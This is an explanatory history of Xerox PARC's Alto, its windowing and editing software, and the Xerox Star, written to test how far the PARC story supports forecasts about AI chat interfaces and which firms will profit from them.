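# Xerox PARC as a Precedent for AI: What the Graphical Interface Era Shows About Changes in Computing

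## What PARC was and what a historical analogy claims

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is a laboratory that Xerox, the photocopier company, opened in California in 1970. Over the next decade, its researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show any image. They also linked Altos to each other and to laser printers over a local network. The windows, icons and menus on today's computers descend from that work. They are the parts of a graphical user interface (GUI), which lets people operate a computer through pictures on a screen, usually with a pointing device.

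Most people use artificial intelligence (AI) through a chatbot, which answers typed requests using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text. People who write about AI often cite PARC as a precedent to answer two questions. The first is whether typing to a chatbot will be a passing stage, as typing commands was for most computer users. The second is whether the companies that invented the technology will be the ones to profit from it. These writers often start the story at PARC, although its researchers built on about ten years of earlier work.

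### Computing before PARC

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most people who used a computer never touched it. They wrote a program, usually on punched cards, and handed it to an operator, who ran it along with other people's jobs in what was called batch processing. As the Stanford computer scientist James Landay describes it in Stanford HAI's *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019), users submitted their code, waited for the results, checked whether the program had computed what they expected, and began again. Because users had to wait for each run, one mistyped character could waste hours.

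Time-sharing shortened the wait. Many users sat at terminals connected to one central computer, which worked on each person's program for a moment before moving to the next, so quickly that nobody noticed the turns. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, explains the strong economic reason to share. By a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, a mainframe's power rose with the square of its price. Ten departments that could each afford a machine with a power of 1 could pool their money to buy one with a power of 100, giving each department a share worth 10. Under that rule, buying a computer for every person was a waste of money.

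The Compatible Time-Sharing System at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began running in 1961. By 1964 it served 24 terminals across the campus. It later served 160, of which 30 could be in use at once. By the mid-1970s nearly every mainframe on sale offered time-sharing.

People at these terminals typically worked through a command line, typing instructions from memory. The command line later moved to personal computers. Saxton (2026), in *The Anything App*, recalls using DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows, as a child and learning directory paths, command switches (short codes that change what a command does) and the exact spelling of everything. To copy a letter to a floppy disk, a DOS user typed "copy", the file's location and the name of the destination drive. If any of it was wrong, the computer returned an error message and the user tried again.

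Charles Thacker, who led the design of the Alto's hardware, wrote in *Personal Distributed Computing* that time-sharing had made computing cheaper and more accessible but had done little to improve how people and machines interact. His colleague Butler Lampson explains why in a history of the Alto's software. The usual argument for sharing was that machines are fast and people are slow, which is true while people type and read a few lines of text. But Lampson (1988) points out that a person can pick out a pattern on a full page of text or graphs in a fraction of a second, and a computer that has to draw pages at that speed is the slower of the two. It then makes sense to give each person a whole machine, provided somebody can pay for it.

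### Sketchpad, NLS and the money behind them

Researchers had already shown what a fast screen might be good for. In the early 1960s Ivan Sutherland, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that let people draw directly on a display. Sutherland (1963), in *Sketchpad*, presented it as a way for a person and a computer to converse through line drawings, because having to write everything out had slowed such exchanges. The user drew with a light pen, and the computer tracked its position on the screen. The user could then grab a shape and turn or resize it, and could split the screen to show a close-up in one half. The light pen was older than Sutherland's program, and the National Research Council credits it to Whirlwind and SAGE, the air-defense computers of the 1950s.

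Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wanted to put a whole office's written work on the screen. Its oN-Line System, or NLS, kept all of a group's documents in the computer and showed them on a display that resembled an ordinary sheet of paper and could be divided into four work areas. Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* recounts that the group compared light pens, trackballs, joysticks and a knee-operated switch to find a good way of pointing at the text. Engelbart settled on the first mouse, a brick-sized block of wood from 1964 with two wheels set at right angles underneath to track its movement. One advantage was that it stayed in place when the user let go to type.

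Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco in December 1968. Lampson recalls that the system deeply impressed many of the people who later built the Alto, but that it was too expensive for practical use. Each NLS workstation depended on a shared mainframe.

Much of the money came from the US Defense Department. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, opened an office for computing research in 1962. The first director was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had argued two years earlier for "man-computer symbiosis", in which people and computers would think through problems together. Sutherland succeeded him in 1964, and Robert Taylor took over in 1966. The office began with $7 million a year, which according to Fong was more than all other government budgets for computing research combined. It preferred teams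 to individuals, and a program manager with a good idea had to convince only two superiors. Engelbart's group grew from two people to nearly fifty with ARPA's support.

Other public agencies besides ARPA also funded this work. The Army, Navy and Air Force paid for Sketchpad, and NASA and the Air Force backed Engelbart before ARPA did. Fong objects that popular histories trace the GUI from Microsoft and Apple back to Xerox and no further, which leaves out the government's role. Fong is arguing a case, but people who worked at PARC give much the same account. Lampson begins with Licklider. Alan Kay, who led one of PARC's research groups, also traces personal computing to the ARPA community of the 1960s, though Kay (1993), in *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, calls allocating credit accurately "intractably difficult".

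### Why Xerox opened a laboratory

In late 1969 the chairman of Xerox, Peter McColough, told a meeting of New York securities analysts that the company would develop "the architecture of information". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), McColough's speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had a specific definition in mind. Legend has it that McColough then told his head of research, Jack Goldman, to start a laboratory and find out what the phrase meant, but Goldman recalled that the laboratory was his own suggestion. Xerox had just bought Scientific Data Systems, a mainframe manufacturer, and he told McColough that a company in the computer business needed a computer laboratory.

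Xerox also had a commercial worry. Lampson writes that copiers seemed unlikely to remain a high-growth business into the 1980s, while electronics looked set to change the offices that bought copiers. Xerox wanted research it could turn into office products by then.

Goldman hired George Pake, a physicist and university provost, to run the center, and Pake largely kept the rest of Xerox away from the researchers. PARC opened with three laboratories, two of which matter for the history of interfaces:

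- The Computer Science Laboratory built the Alto and most of its software. Taylor, who had left ARPA in 1969, recruited its staff, and Jerome Elkind managed it from 1971 to 1976.
- The Systems Science Laboratory housed Kay's Learning Research Group, which wrote Smalltalk, a programming system intended for children as well as adults.

The third was the General Science Laboratory. An optics laboratory followed when Gary Starkweather brought the idea of a laser printer from Xerox's research center in Webster, New York.

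Taylor hired people whose work ARPA had funded. Nine of PARC's first twenty or so employees came from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, which several veterans of an ARPA time-sharing project had formed. About a dozen of Engelbart's people came from SRI, including Bill English, who had done the detailed design of the mouse.

The PARC researchers' first big machine was a time-sharing computer. They wanted a PDP-10, but its maker, Digital Equipment Corporation, was a rival of the company Xerox had just bought, so they built their own version and named it MAXC. In 1970 Taylor had proposed a network of small computers instead, each with its own display, but Thacker and Lampson thought it was too early. By 1972, Thacker writes, semiconductors had improved enough that the difficulties no longer looked overwhelming, and the design of the Alto began. The idea was several years old by then, but the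 price and performance of the parts had improved.

### How an analogy makes a forecast

A forecast by analogy uses a known case, the source case, to predict what will happen in another, the target case. The forecaster makes a mapping, which pairs parts of the source case with parts of the target case, and then concludes that something that happened in the source case will have a counterpart in the target case.

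In his history, Lampson estimates that an Alto would have sold for $40,000 in 1974, too much for nearly all customers. Ten years later, about $3,500 bought a personal computer whose memory and disk each held four times as much as the Alto's, though its display was only half as big. The price fell by an average of more than a fifth a year over the decade, before counting the extra memory. Meanwhile, PARC had built the Dorado, which was about ten times as powerful as the Alto but still unaffordable when Lampson was writing. He expected affordable Dorados by the late 1980s.

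Here the Alto is the source case and the Dorado is the target case. The mapping pairs the Alto's chips and disks with the Dorado's, and the conclusion is that the Dorado's price will drop. The argument is good because the same cause acts on both machines. Manufacturers kept finding ways to make the same components for less.

A $40,000 hand-carved desk resembles the Alto in that it stands in an office, costs far more than most buyers will pay and impresses visitors. But the desk's future price depends on timber and a carpenter's hours, so the Alto gives no reason to expect a cheap version of the desk in ten years. An analogy supports its conclusion only if both cases share the cause of the original outcome and that cause is still at work. The Dorado, too, would have stayed expensive if progress in chips had stopped in 1980.

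Many comparisons between AI and earlier technologies stay within computing. In *the X moment for AI*, Web Directions, which runs conferences for web developers, examines the habit of announcing "the iPhone moment" or "the web moment" for AI. On the simplest reading, which it dismisses as banal, such phrases mean only that a technology has arrived and is spreading. A more useful reading is that AI might be a platform on which other people build products, as the web and the iPhone were. That reading at least names a mechanism someone could check. Battelle (2026), in *The Rhymes of Tech History*, pairs word processing with ChatGPT and spreadsheets with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, to convey what it felt like to report on software in the late 1980s. The pairings may describe that mood accurately, but a shared mood is not a basis for predicting what will happen to ChatGPT.

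### Four claims that rest on PARC

In discussions of AI, PARC serves as evidence for four separate claims.

1. A crude first interface gives way to a better one. Most people stopped typing commands once they had windows and a mouse, so today's ways of using AI should also give way to something easier.
2. The inventor loses the market. Xerox built the modern personal computer and Apple and Microsoft made fortunes from it, so a company that invents an AI technology may watch others profit; Google is the usual candidate.
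3. Mass use comes long after the invention. The GUI became common on personal computers in the 1990s, some 30 years after the SRI research it drew on, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999).
4. A small, well-funded group can build the future early. PARC's policy, as Lampson describes it, was to start on a new kind of system five to ten years before it could be a commercial product, and Thacker never had more than five people working mainly on hardware.

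One of these claims could be true and the other false, since they depend on different causes. Even if Xerox's management had sold the Alto's descendants brilliantly, the public might still have waited years for cheap memory. Some of the evidence does overlap, though. PARC had graphical computers years before the public did, partly because Xerox paid in 1973 for hardware that ordinary buyers could not afford until the 1980s. Anyone who applies either claim to AI needs to say whether a similar price gap exists now.

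Another difficulty with the claim about interfaces is that people disagree about which past interface AI resembles. Saxton compares conversation to the GUI when it was new. On this view, the GUI will survive in a smaller role, as the command line did among professionals. Bill Gates has also likened AI to the first GUI he saw. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy instead compares the chatbot to the command line, with the graphical interface for AI still to come. So the same history can support a forecast that people will talk to their computers or that they will soon tire of doing so.

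PARC is probably the favorite precedent because it is so well known and can support different arguments. August (2026) begins *Whatever Happened To The Computer Of Tomorrow, Anyway?*, an article on the Alto, by assuming that readers have already heard of it. The PARC story is about the interface itself, and most readers are looking at the result as they read. Because the story includes both a triumph and a blunder, people can use it to argue for research funding or to warn executives. The engineers also left unusually detailed accounts of their work.

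The familiar version of the PARC story begins with Xerox, and that starting point affects the lessons drawn from it. Counting from Sketchpad in 1963 instead of the first Alto in 1973 adds ten years to the wait for mass use. It also makes the achievement look less like the work of a small group, because ARPA and the armed services had already spent years paying to train many of the group's members and test their ideas.

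## The Alto and the software written for it

The Alto was an experiment in giving each person a whole computer instead of a share of one. In December 1972, when Charles Thacker had just started on the hardware, Butler Lampson urged his colleagues in *Why Alto* (Lampson, 1972) to build 10 to 30 of the machines. Alan Kay wanted most of them for his research with children, but Lampson saw a use for them in almost every project in the laboratory. He expected the Alto to demonstrate the group's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers if they were correct, and wrote that if they were wrong, "we can find out why."

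The project came about partly through office politics. In May 1972 Kay asked for the resources to build a few small computers. An executive whom he calls only "X" turned him down, on the grounds that Xerox had just paid for MAXC, the time-sharing machine, and a request for personal computers would confuse headquarters. In September, while the executive was away on a task force, Lampson and Thacker asked Kay whether he had any money, and he had about $230,000. Kay recalls that he wanted a computer for children, Lampson wanted a PDP-10 for $500, and Thacker wanted a machine ten times as fast as the Nova, a common minicomputer. Thacker had also bet that he could build a whole machine in three months.

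*Alto* (Thacker, McCreight and colleagues, 1979), the designers' technical description, dates the design to early 1973. In later accounts, Thacker and Kay both say that work began in November 1972 and that the first prototypes were running in April 1973. Kay calls this interval a little over three months, although it was more than four. The first picture on the screen was the Cookie Monster from *Sesame Street*.

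### The price of half a million dots

The Alto had a keyboard, a three-button mouse, a removable 2.5-megabyte disk and a connection to the Ethernet, the local network that PARC was developing at the same time. Its upright screen was almost exactly the size of a sheet of typing paper. The designers took paper as their model because people had spent centuries working out how to use it, and because ink can go anywhere on a page. They chose a bitmapped display to get the same freedom, since it can show any image by storing each dot separately in the computer's memory.

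Thacker and colleagues estimated that a display using black-and-white dots would need 25 to 100 million bits per page to imitate print well. Shades of gray would allow coarser dots, but a page would still need at least 8 million bits, which was more than PARC could afford in 1973. The designers settled for about 70 dots to the inch, which they found was enough for people to read ordinary text comfortably.

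The Alto's screen was 606 dots wide and 808 high. At one bit per dot, a full-screen picture took 61,206 bytes, or 47 percent of the standard machine's 128 kilobytes of memory. (Thacker and colleagues give the width as 608 dots, a multiple of 16, because the machine stored the picture in 16-bit units. This adds about 200 bytes.) The computer also had to read the picture out of memory repeatedly to keep it on the screen, so a program's instructions took about three times as long with the display running.

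In his memo, Lampson estimated that an Alto would cost $10,500, split about equally among the disk, the memory and everything else. By that estimate, the memory would have cost about $3,500, including more than $1,600 for the part that held the picture. According to Thacker, the first 60 machines actually cost about $18,000 each, and a redesign in 1975 reduced that to about $12,000. The Computer History Museum's *Alto I CPU with monitor, mouse, keyboard and 5-key chording keyset* attributes to Thacker a cost of $12,000 for the first Alto, but his own paper gives that figure for the redesigned model.

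Lampson also challenged the old rule that sharing a big computer was always the better bargain. He claimed that PARC had spent about twice as much per laboratory member on MAXC, its shared machine, as an Alto would cost. At the estimated $10,500 per Alto, that put MAXC at about $21,000 per person, but the first Altos actually cost $18,000, so most of the saving disappears. The better argument was that a personal machine is predictable. A time-sharing system slows down when other people log on, and the PARC researcher Jim Morris liked to point out that the Alto "doesn't run faster at night".

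The Alto was a financial bet that memory would keep getting cheaper, and its circuit boards show how quickly that happened. The first machines used memory chips that held about a thousand bits each, so a million bits took about a thousand chips. The 1975 redesign used chips with four times the original capacity. The 1979 version used chips with sixteen times the original capacity, so a million bits took only about 64, not counting the extra chips for catching errors.

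The Alto's designers were betting that chips would improve, but they gave programs no convenient way to use more memory than the first Alto had. When later versions offered up to 512 kilobytes, most software could not easily use the extra space, and programmers spent a lot of time squeezing their work into the original amount. Thacker calls this "a fairly serious error" and says that the designers understood neither how fast chips would improve nor how long the Alto would last.

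The designers also underestimated how many people would want an Alto. Thacker and colleagues counted several hundred in regular use in early 1979, more than ten times what the designers had expected. Thacker later put total production at 60 of the original model and about 1,500 of its successors, while Kay recalls some 2,000. These later figures are higher partly because they count machines built rather than machines in use. According to *Y Combinator's Xerox Alto* (2016), Kay gave an Alto to Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, after Altman told him it would be fun to see one working.

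### Overlapping windows

Kay's group wrote its software in Smalltalk, a language in which a program consists of objects. Each object contains its own information and the procedures for handling it, and the rest of the program can make the object do something only by sending it a message. Kay compares the arrangement to thousands of small computers on a fast network. A window on the screen was an object, and Kay thinks his group redesigned the window more often than anything else in Smalltalk.

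The Alto needed windows because its screen was too small. Kay (2003), in *Dynabook Usability*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, says that his calculations from 1968 onward kept showing that people would need about a million dots to do "mostly everything". At PARC he could count on half a million at best. Earlier systems had divided the screen into separate areas, but on such a small screen this left every area cramped.

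Kay realized in the shower that the areas could overlap, like documents on a desk. Suppose two documents each need three-quarters of the page. They cannot fit side by side, but if they overlap, each can be full size, and the user loses only the ability to see all of both at once. When the user wants the one underneath, the computer redraws it on top. The graphics screens that Kay knew from the 1960s could not do this without an enormous amount of work, because they built pictures out of lines and had no easy way to hide the part of one drawing that lay behind another. On a bitmapped display, whatever the program paints last replaces the dots that were there.

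Kay and his colleague Diana Merry first tried windows that moved smoothly as the user dragged them. Films of the tests in early 1973 show text sliding around the screen, but about four times too slowly to be practical. The group settled for a simpler version, in which the user moved, resized or closed a window by pointing at its corners. They took this use of corners from GRAIL, a system Kay had seen at the RAND Corporation in 1968.

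Speed was a problem for every program that used the whole screen. To scroll a full page with the Alto's ordinary instructions, a program had to move 808 rows of 38 words, or 30,704 words in all. Each word was 16 bits and needed at least one instruction to fetch it and another to store it. With the display running, an instruction took 3 to 9 microseconds, so scrolling the page took about a fifth to a half of a second. Moving the picture sideways by anything other than a multiple of 16 dots took longer, because the program had to split every word and recombine the pieces.

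Merry wrote an early routine for moving blocks of dots. Dan Ingalls, who did most of the work of making Smalltalk run, turned it into a single fast operation called BitBlt (short for "bit boundary block transfer"). BitBlt combines a source rectangle of dots with a destination rectangle. It can copy the source over the destination, add the source's black dots to what is already there, erase those dots or reverse them.

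Most of what happens on a graphical screen can be done with BitBlt. To draw a letter, BitBlt copies a small rectangle from a stored picture of the alphabet. To scroll, it copies the contents of a window slightly higher up. Before a menu pops up, the program saves the patch of screen that the menu will cover, then copies it back afterwards. To highlight something, the program swaps black and white, and a second swap restores the original.

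The Computer Science Laboratory next door preferred windows that did not overlap. In its tiled systems, windows filled the screen in one or two columns, and when one grew, its neighbor shrank. According to Lampson, a tiled system does more of the arranging for the user but has room for only four or five windows in a column. He adds that an overlapping system can hold any number and show the top ones completely, though the user may lose track of those at the bottom.

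Memory partly explains this disagreement. The Alto could build its screen out of horizontal strips and set aside no memory for blank ones, such as the space between two lines of text. This reduced the memory needed to display a page of text from 61,000 bytes to about 50,000, and the laboratory's text editor would not have fit without the saving. But each strip ran the full width of the screen, so windows could not sit side by side or overlap, and the editor stacked them from top to bottom. Taste mattered too, since the same laboratory kept tiling windows in Cedar, a later system for computers with much more memory.

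### Bravo, Gypsy and the trouble with modes

That text editor was Bravo, which Lampson designed with Charles Simonyi, who later took its ideas to Microsoft. Simonyi and others improved it from 1974 to 1978. Bravo was a WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") editor, which meant the screen showed a document as it would print, with its italics, Greek letters and line breaks. Users did not have to run a separate program to see the effect of their formatting instructions. Thacker calls Bravo the first editor of this kind, but Kay calls miniMOUSE, which Larry Tesler wrote in Smalltalk, the "first real WYSIWYG galley editor at PARC". A galley is a continuous column of text without page breaks. At first Bravo did not show finished pages either, because laying them out was too much for the Alto.

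Bravo stayed fast on a slow machine by rarely moving text. When a user opened a document, Bravo recorded it as a single piece, the whole file on disk. If the user replaced a word in the middle, Bravo wrote the new word to a scratch file and updated its record to list three pieces: the text before the word, the new word and the text after it. The original file did not change. The work therefore depended on the number of changes, not the length of the document. Formatting worked similarly, so italicizing 60,000 characters took only a few instructions per piece.

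Thacker names Bravo as the first and most important of three programs that made the Alto popular with technical staff across Xerox. The others were Laurel, an email program from 1978, and a set of tools for designing circuits. Dozens of fast laser printers around the company could print what Bravo users saw on their screens. By 1983 more than 4,000 people at Xerox used email regularly.

One awkward feature of Bravo was its reliance on modes. A mode is a state in which a key or click has a different effect than usual. Lampson's test is whether typing "A" always inserts an "A" or sometimes does something else, such as adding a file. Bravo treated letters sometimes as text and sometimes as commands. In a well-known cautionary tale, a user typed "edit" while Bravo was waiting for a command. The "e" selected the whole document, the "d" deleted it, the "i" began an insertion, and the "t" was inserted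 as text, leaving a document that contained only that letter.

Tesler disliked the modes in the office system that Engelbart's former colleagues were rebuilding at PARC. His miniMOUSE had almost no modes, and he tested it on many people when, according to Kay, such user studies were almost unheard of. Kay filmed the tests and remembers how much the participants enjoyed themselves. Their enjoyment is weak evidence of how well they worked, but the tests do show that someone had begun observing users.

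Tesler and Tim Mott then designed an editor called Gypsy for Ginn, a textbook publisher that Xerox owned. They began by watching Ginn's editors at work. The editors moved passages in a paper manuscript by cutting them out and pasting them elsewhere, and Gypsy let people do the same on the screen.

Cutting and pasting also removed a mode. If an editing program has a single command for moving text, the user gives the command and then has to point to the new position. Until they do, a click means something different than usual. Gypsy divided the job into two complete steps. The user selected a passage with the mouse and cut it, and the program stored it. No command was pending, so the user could scroll to another page or correct a spelling mistake before choosing a new position and pasting the passage there.

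The order of actions mattered in the same way. In most Alto programs the user first selected something and then said what to do with it, so a user who made a wrong selection could select again without harm. Lampson credits Gypsy with many of the Alto's ideas about handling the mouse and keyboard, and with showing files inside folders and folders inside drawers, which Xerox later used in its Star product. He also says that tiny differences in how a program responded to its user could make it much easier or harder to work with, and that more than ten years later there was still a lot to learn.

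### Testing the mouse

PARC adopted Engelbart's mouse before anyone there had measured how good it was. In 1978 Stuart Card, Bill English and Betty Burr published a comparison of the mouse with three other ways to select text on a screen. One was a pressure-sensing joystick that moved the cursor faster the harder the user pushed. The other two were sets of keys. Step keys moved the cursor in one direction at a time, and text keys jumped it through the text by units such as a word or a line. The mouse was the fastest and led to the fewest errors.

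The more interesting result concerned how much room was left for improvement. Psychologists already had a formula, Fitts's law, for how long people take to move a hand to a target. In its original form it is

T = a + b log₂(2D/W),

where T is the time, D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants found by experiment. Because of the logarithm, doubling the distance adds a fixed amount of time, equal to b, instead of doubling the total. Making the target half as wide adds the same amount.

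The mouse followed Fitts's law, and Thacker reports that people could select a target with it as efficiently as by pointing with the hand. Human ability, rather than the device, therefore limited performance. Thacker compares the mouse with the compact disc, which reproduces sound about as well as people can hear it, and complains that inventors of new pointing devices often overlook this human limit.

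English helped design the mouse, so he was not a neutral judge, and the test covered only one task. Thacker says a pencil or a graphics tablet works better for freehand drawing. Kay hated the mouse and designed a replacement, for use with a portable computer, that the user would hold more like a pen. Still, the test helps explain why the mouse lasted. It already worked about as fast as the hand can, so a successor would have to be better in some way other than speed.

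### The Dynabook and what became of it

Kay thought of the Alto as a stopgap, and his group called it the "interim Dynabook". The Dynabook was a notebook-sized computer he had imagined in 1968. He made a cardboard model, poured in lead pellets to find out how heavy it could be, and decided it should weigh less than two pounds. The Dynabook would have a flat screen, a keyboard, a stylus and a wireless connection. He worked out from the rate of progress in chips that the electronics would fit behind the screen by the late 1970s or early 1980s.

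The Dynabook's hardware was less radical than Kay's idea that its owners would make their own tools on it. Kay had visited schools where children were writing programs in Logo, a language that Seymour Papert and others had designed for them, and he came away thinking of the computer as a medium like print, in which literate people can write as well as read.

Smalltalk was supposed to make this possible, and for a while it seemed to. From 1973 Adele Goldberg taught it to children from Palo Alto schools. They started with a working example, a box on the screen named Joe that could turn and grow, and then altered it. One 12-year-old wrote a painting program, another wrote an illustration program, and a 15-year-old wrote one for designing circuits. Kay later warned against reading too much into these results. Palo Alto children were hardly average, and he thinks about 5 percent of people take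 naturally to any given pursuit, while most of the rest can learn it only with time.

Kay's doubts began in the spring of 1974, when he taught 20 adults at PARC who were not programmers. They got through the early material faster than the children had. Then one of them proposed a small database like a card file, and nobody in the class could come close to writing it. Kay wrote the program himself that night and explained it the next day, but they still could not do it on their own. When he went through the program again, he counted 17 ideas that a beginner would not find obvious. The students had learned the language without learning how to design a program in it.

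Goldberg responded with planning forms on which children described in plain English what each object should do before they wrote any code. The forms worked well, and Kay came to believe that the group should have kept teaching children for years, as schools do with writing. Instead, Smalltalk developed to suit professionals. The 1976 version ran up to 180 times as fast as its predecessor. A few years later, Kay was shocked to realize that no child had programmed in Smalltalk since that version came out.

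In January 1978, ten of Xerox's top executives came to PARC, and Kay's group had to help them program something real in two 90-minute sessions. To prepare, the group spent two months building a kit for simulating workplaces, with parts such as workers, stations and jobs, and isolated it from Smalltalk so that no executive would see a Smalltalk error message. Nine of the ten finished a simulation from their own line of business, and one discovered a serious flaw in how his company staffed a circuit board production line. They could do this because experts had already made the 17 or so difficult decisions for them, an approach that had replaced the original aim.

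Outside Kay's group, programming by users received little attention. Lampson admits that the Alto gave people fewer ways to automate their work than Unix, an operating system popular with programmers, and that its builders went too far in leaving such things out. He says this happened because working directly with what was on the screen was "so new and enthralling". Kay's explanation is different, but both may be right, since Lampson was thinking mainly of people who could already program and Kay of people who could not.

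In 1972 Lampson predicted in a journal that powerful, cheap computers would lead "millions of people" to write their own programs, and that almost everyone else would be a potential customer for serious programs. The second prediction describes the personal computer business well. Most people who use a graphical interface choose among things that a programmer has already provided, even on a modern laptop with a flat screen and a wireless connection.

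### Building on tomorrow's hardware

Technology companies still repeat a slogan that came from PARC, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." Kay said this around 1971 after losing patience with Don Pendery, the head planner at Xerox, who wanted to know about trends and how the company could defend itself against them.

But Kay and his colleagues also made ordinary predictions. They assumed that other companies would keep making chips cheaper, and invented uses for them. Their dates could be well off. In the same 1972 article, Lampson expected that within five years a computer as powerful as a large IBM mainframe would cost perhaps $500 to manufacture. Five years later, Xerox was still paying about $12,000 for each Alto. Lampson was right that computing would get cheaper, and PARC's generous budget allowed it to start work before that happened.

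The researchers built hardware that was ahead of its time and did their daily work on it. Thacker says that demonstrations of what he calls toy systems cannot show whether a design is good. The builders had to rely on a system to learn what was wrong with it. Because they were also its users, every improvement to the editor or the mail program helped them build the next one.

The first Altos ran in April 1973, but Lampson dates the first complete system to October 1976, three and a half years after the first prototype. The basic software was not ready until March 1974, and people still used MAXC for mail, file storage and printing for some time after that. Thacker was surprised by how much software a good interface needed, and found that the software was always more complicated than the hardware it ran on.

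Relying on their own tools also led PARC's researchers to neglect what the laboratory did not need. They had little success with database research because they had few records to keep. Nobody at PARC thought of the spreadsheet, though it would have suited the Alto well. The laboratory had little to calculate apart from its purchase orders and annual budget. Its researchers also spent ten years applying artificial intelligence to office work, including programs meant to understand ordinary language, but Lampson reports that the results were never useful enough to make up for their size and slowness.

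## The Xerox Star: a desktop interface sold as a product

In April 1981 Xerox announced the 8010 Information System, an office computer better known by its internal name, Star. It had a mouse, a bitmapped display, windows and icons. For the first time, customers could buy much of what PARC's researchers had used for years.

The Star was built by Xerox's Systems Development Department, which the company set up in 1975, separately from PARC, to turn PARC's research into products. Its staff came from PARC, the rest of Xerox and outside the company. People often credit PARC with building the Star, and Johnson, Roberts and colleagues (1989), in *The Xerox Star*, a retrospective by some of the system's designers, complain that the trade press kept making this mistake. The mistake is understandable, because Alto veterans such as Thacker and Simonyi joined the department and most of the design and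 prototyping took place in Palo Alto. But most of the programming took place in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and the programmers there missed out on much of what had been learned from the prototypes.

Xerox paid for the Star partly because of the company's laser printers. David Liddle, who left PARC to help start the department, describes the decision in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Liddle* (2020). In 1975 Xerox was selling off what remained of its mainframe business, so a new computer was hard to justify. The project won support on the argument that professionals would use the Star to write handsome documents that only Xerox equipment could print.

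### Designing the interface first

Different people had written the Alto's programs without much coordination, and each program had its own rules. The Star's designers wanted one set of rules for everything. Smith, Irby and colleagues (1982), in *Designing the Star User Interface*, say that the team put about 30 work-years into the interface and worked for two years before writing any product code. (Johnson and colleagues also give a figure of 30, but they include the design of the hardware.)

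The programming took much longer. Harslem and Nelson (1982), in *A retrospective on the development of Star*, count 255,000 lines of code and 93 work-years over three and a half years, during which the staff grew from 20 to 45. Two earlier prototypes had taken another 15 work-years. The team built three successive versions of the software for text, graphics and page layout, and probably wrote more than 400,000 lines in all. A group as small as the one that designed the Alto's hardware may be able to invent something but be far too small to turn it into a product.

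Smith, Irby and colleagues report in *The star user interface*, a companion article, that the finished machine was about three times as fast as an Alto. Its 17-inch screen was 1,024 dots wide and 808 high, enough for two pages side by side. The screen image took up about 103,000 bytes of memory, a fifth of the 512 kilobytes in a typical machine, compared with nearly half of the memory on the Alto. The designers also arranged the memory so that refreshing the screen hardly slowed the processor.

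### The desktop and its rules

The designers assumed that their customers wanted to get work done, had no interest in computers and would use the Star only occasionally. They therefore chose a desktop metaphor, which shows files and devices as office objects. The screen was a gray desk with room for 154 icons, in a grid 14 wide and 11 high. Some icons represented information, such as documents and folders, and others the equipment that handled it, such as printers, file drawers and mail baskets.

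To read a document, the user opened its icon, which expanded into a window. The user never had to start a word processor, because the Star kept all its programs loaded and matched each file to the right one. On most other systems, people started a program and then told it which file to use. Johnson and colleagues admit that this older method has an advantage for users such as programmers, who may want to use several programs on the same file.

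Icons also made file names less important. Before the Star, a secretary at Xerox complained of losing track of the files on her disk, which had names like "memo", "memo071479" and "letter". On the Star's desktop she could have told them apart by where she had put them.

A few generic commands, each with its own key, worked throughout the system. As in most Alto programs, the user selected an object and then chose a command. The Move key moved a word within a sentence, a line within a drawing or a document into a file drawer. The user sent mail by moving a document to the out-basket, whether it was a one-line message or a long report.

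For finer adjustments, the user selected an object and pressed a key to bring up its property sheet, a form showing its current settings and the alternatives. The sheet for text offered eight fonts, about two sizes of each, four styles such as bold and italic that could be on or off, and eight positions relative to the line. That makes

8 × 2 × 2⁴ × 8 = 2,048

combinations, and the user did not have to remember any of them. Some sheets kept extra settings out of sight until the user made a choice that required them.

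The designers also wanted the screen to show the state of the system at all times. Every command had to produce a visible result, even if only a message explaining why the command failed. The Star was an early example of direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. Johnson and colleagues compare it to fetching a book from a library shelf yourself instead of asking someone to get it.

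### Printing a report

Suppose a user has finished a report and wants a copy on paper.

1. The user points at the report's icon and clicks the left mouse button. The icon turns from mostly white to mostly black, which shows that it is selected.
2. The user presses the Copy key. The pointer changes shape because the Star is now waiting for a destination.
3. The user points at a printer icon and clicks. The report joins the printer's queue, and the user can go back to work while it prints.

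The Star had no Print command. The printer could be in the same room or in another country, and the steps were the same.

The designers' 1982 articles describe printing with the Move key instead, which led to a long argument about what should happen to the report's icon afterwards. Documents disappeared from the desktop when the user moved them to the out-basket or a file drawer, so a printed document should arguably disappear too. But users also knew that an office copier gives back the original, which was a reason to keep the icon.

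The team decided that after a document was printed, its icon should go back where it came from. One reason was that people understood the desktop by comparing it with a real office. Smith and colleagues also worried that someone would perfect a document, print it and find it gone. Deleting a document after printing would lose it permanently, whereas a mailed document still existed in the recipient's in-basket.

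Step 2 also creates a mode, which Gypsy had avoided by separating cutting from pasting. Johnson and colleagues concede that the Star could have used fewer modes, but they defend this one, arguing that the pointer's shape makes it obvious and that people think of copying as a single action and so rarely stop halfway.

### What the user tests found

A group of about six people at Xerox tested the Star's design for roughly three years. In *Human Factors Testing in the Design of Xerox's 8010 'Star' Office Workstation*, Bewley, Roberts and colleagues (1983) report more than 15 experiments, most of them small, with over 200 participants in total.

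One of the tests dealt with the number of buttons on the mouse. The Alto's mouse had three, and users had trouble remembering what each button did in each program. The testers compared six ways of selecting text: one used a single button, four used two and one used three. Four people tried each design, and half of them had used a mouse before. The average selection time was about 13 seconds with one button, about 12 with three and 9.9 with the best two-button design.

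About two-thirds of the errors came from stopping too early or too late when dragging across the text. Another 20 percent came from clicking too many times, and the rest from pressing the wrong button. The team then created a seventh design without dragging. The user clicked the left button to select a character, clicked again to enlarge the selection to a word, a sentence or a paragraph, and clicked the right button to extend it to another point. Four new participants, only one of whom had used a mouse, averaged just under 8 seconds.

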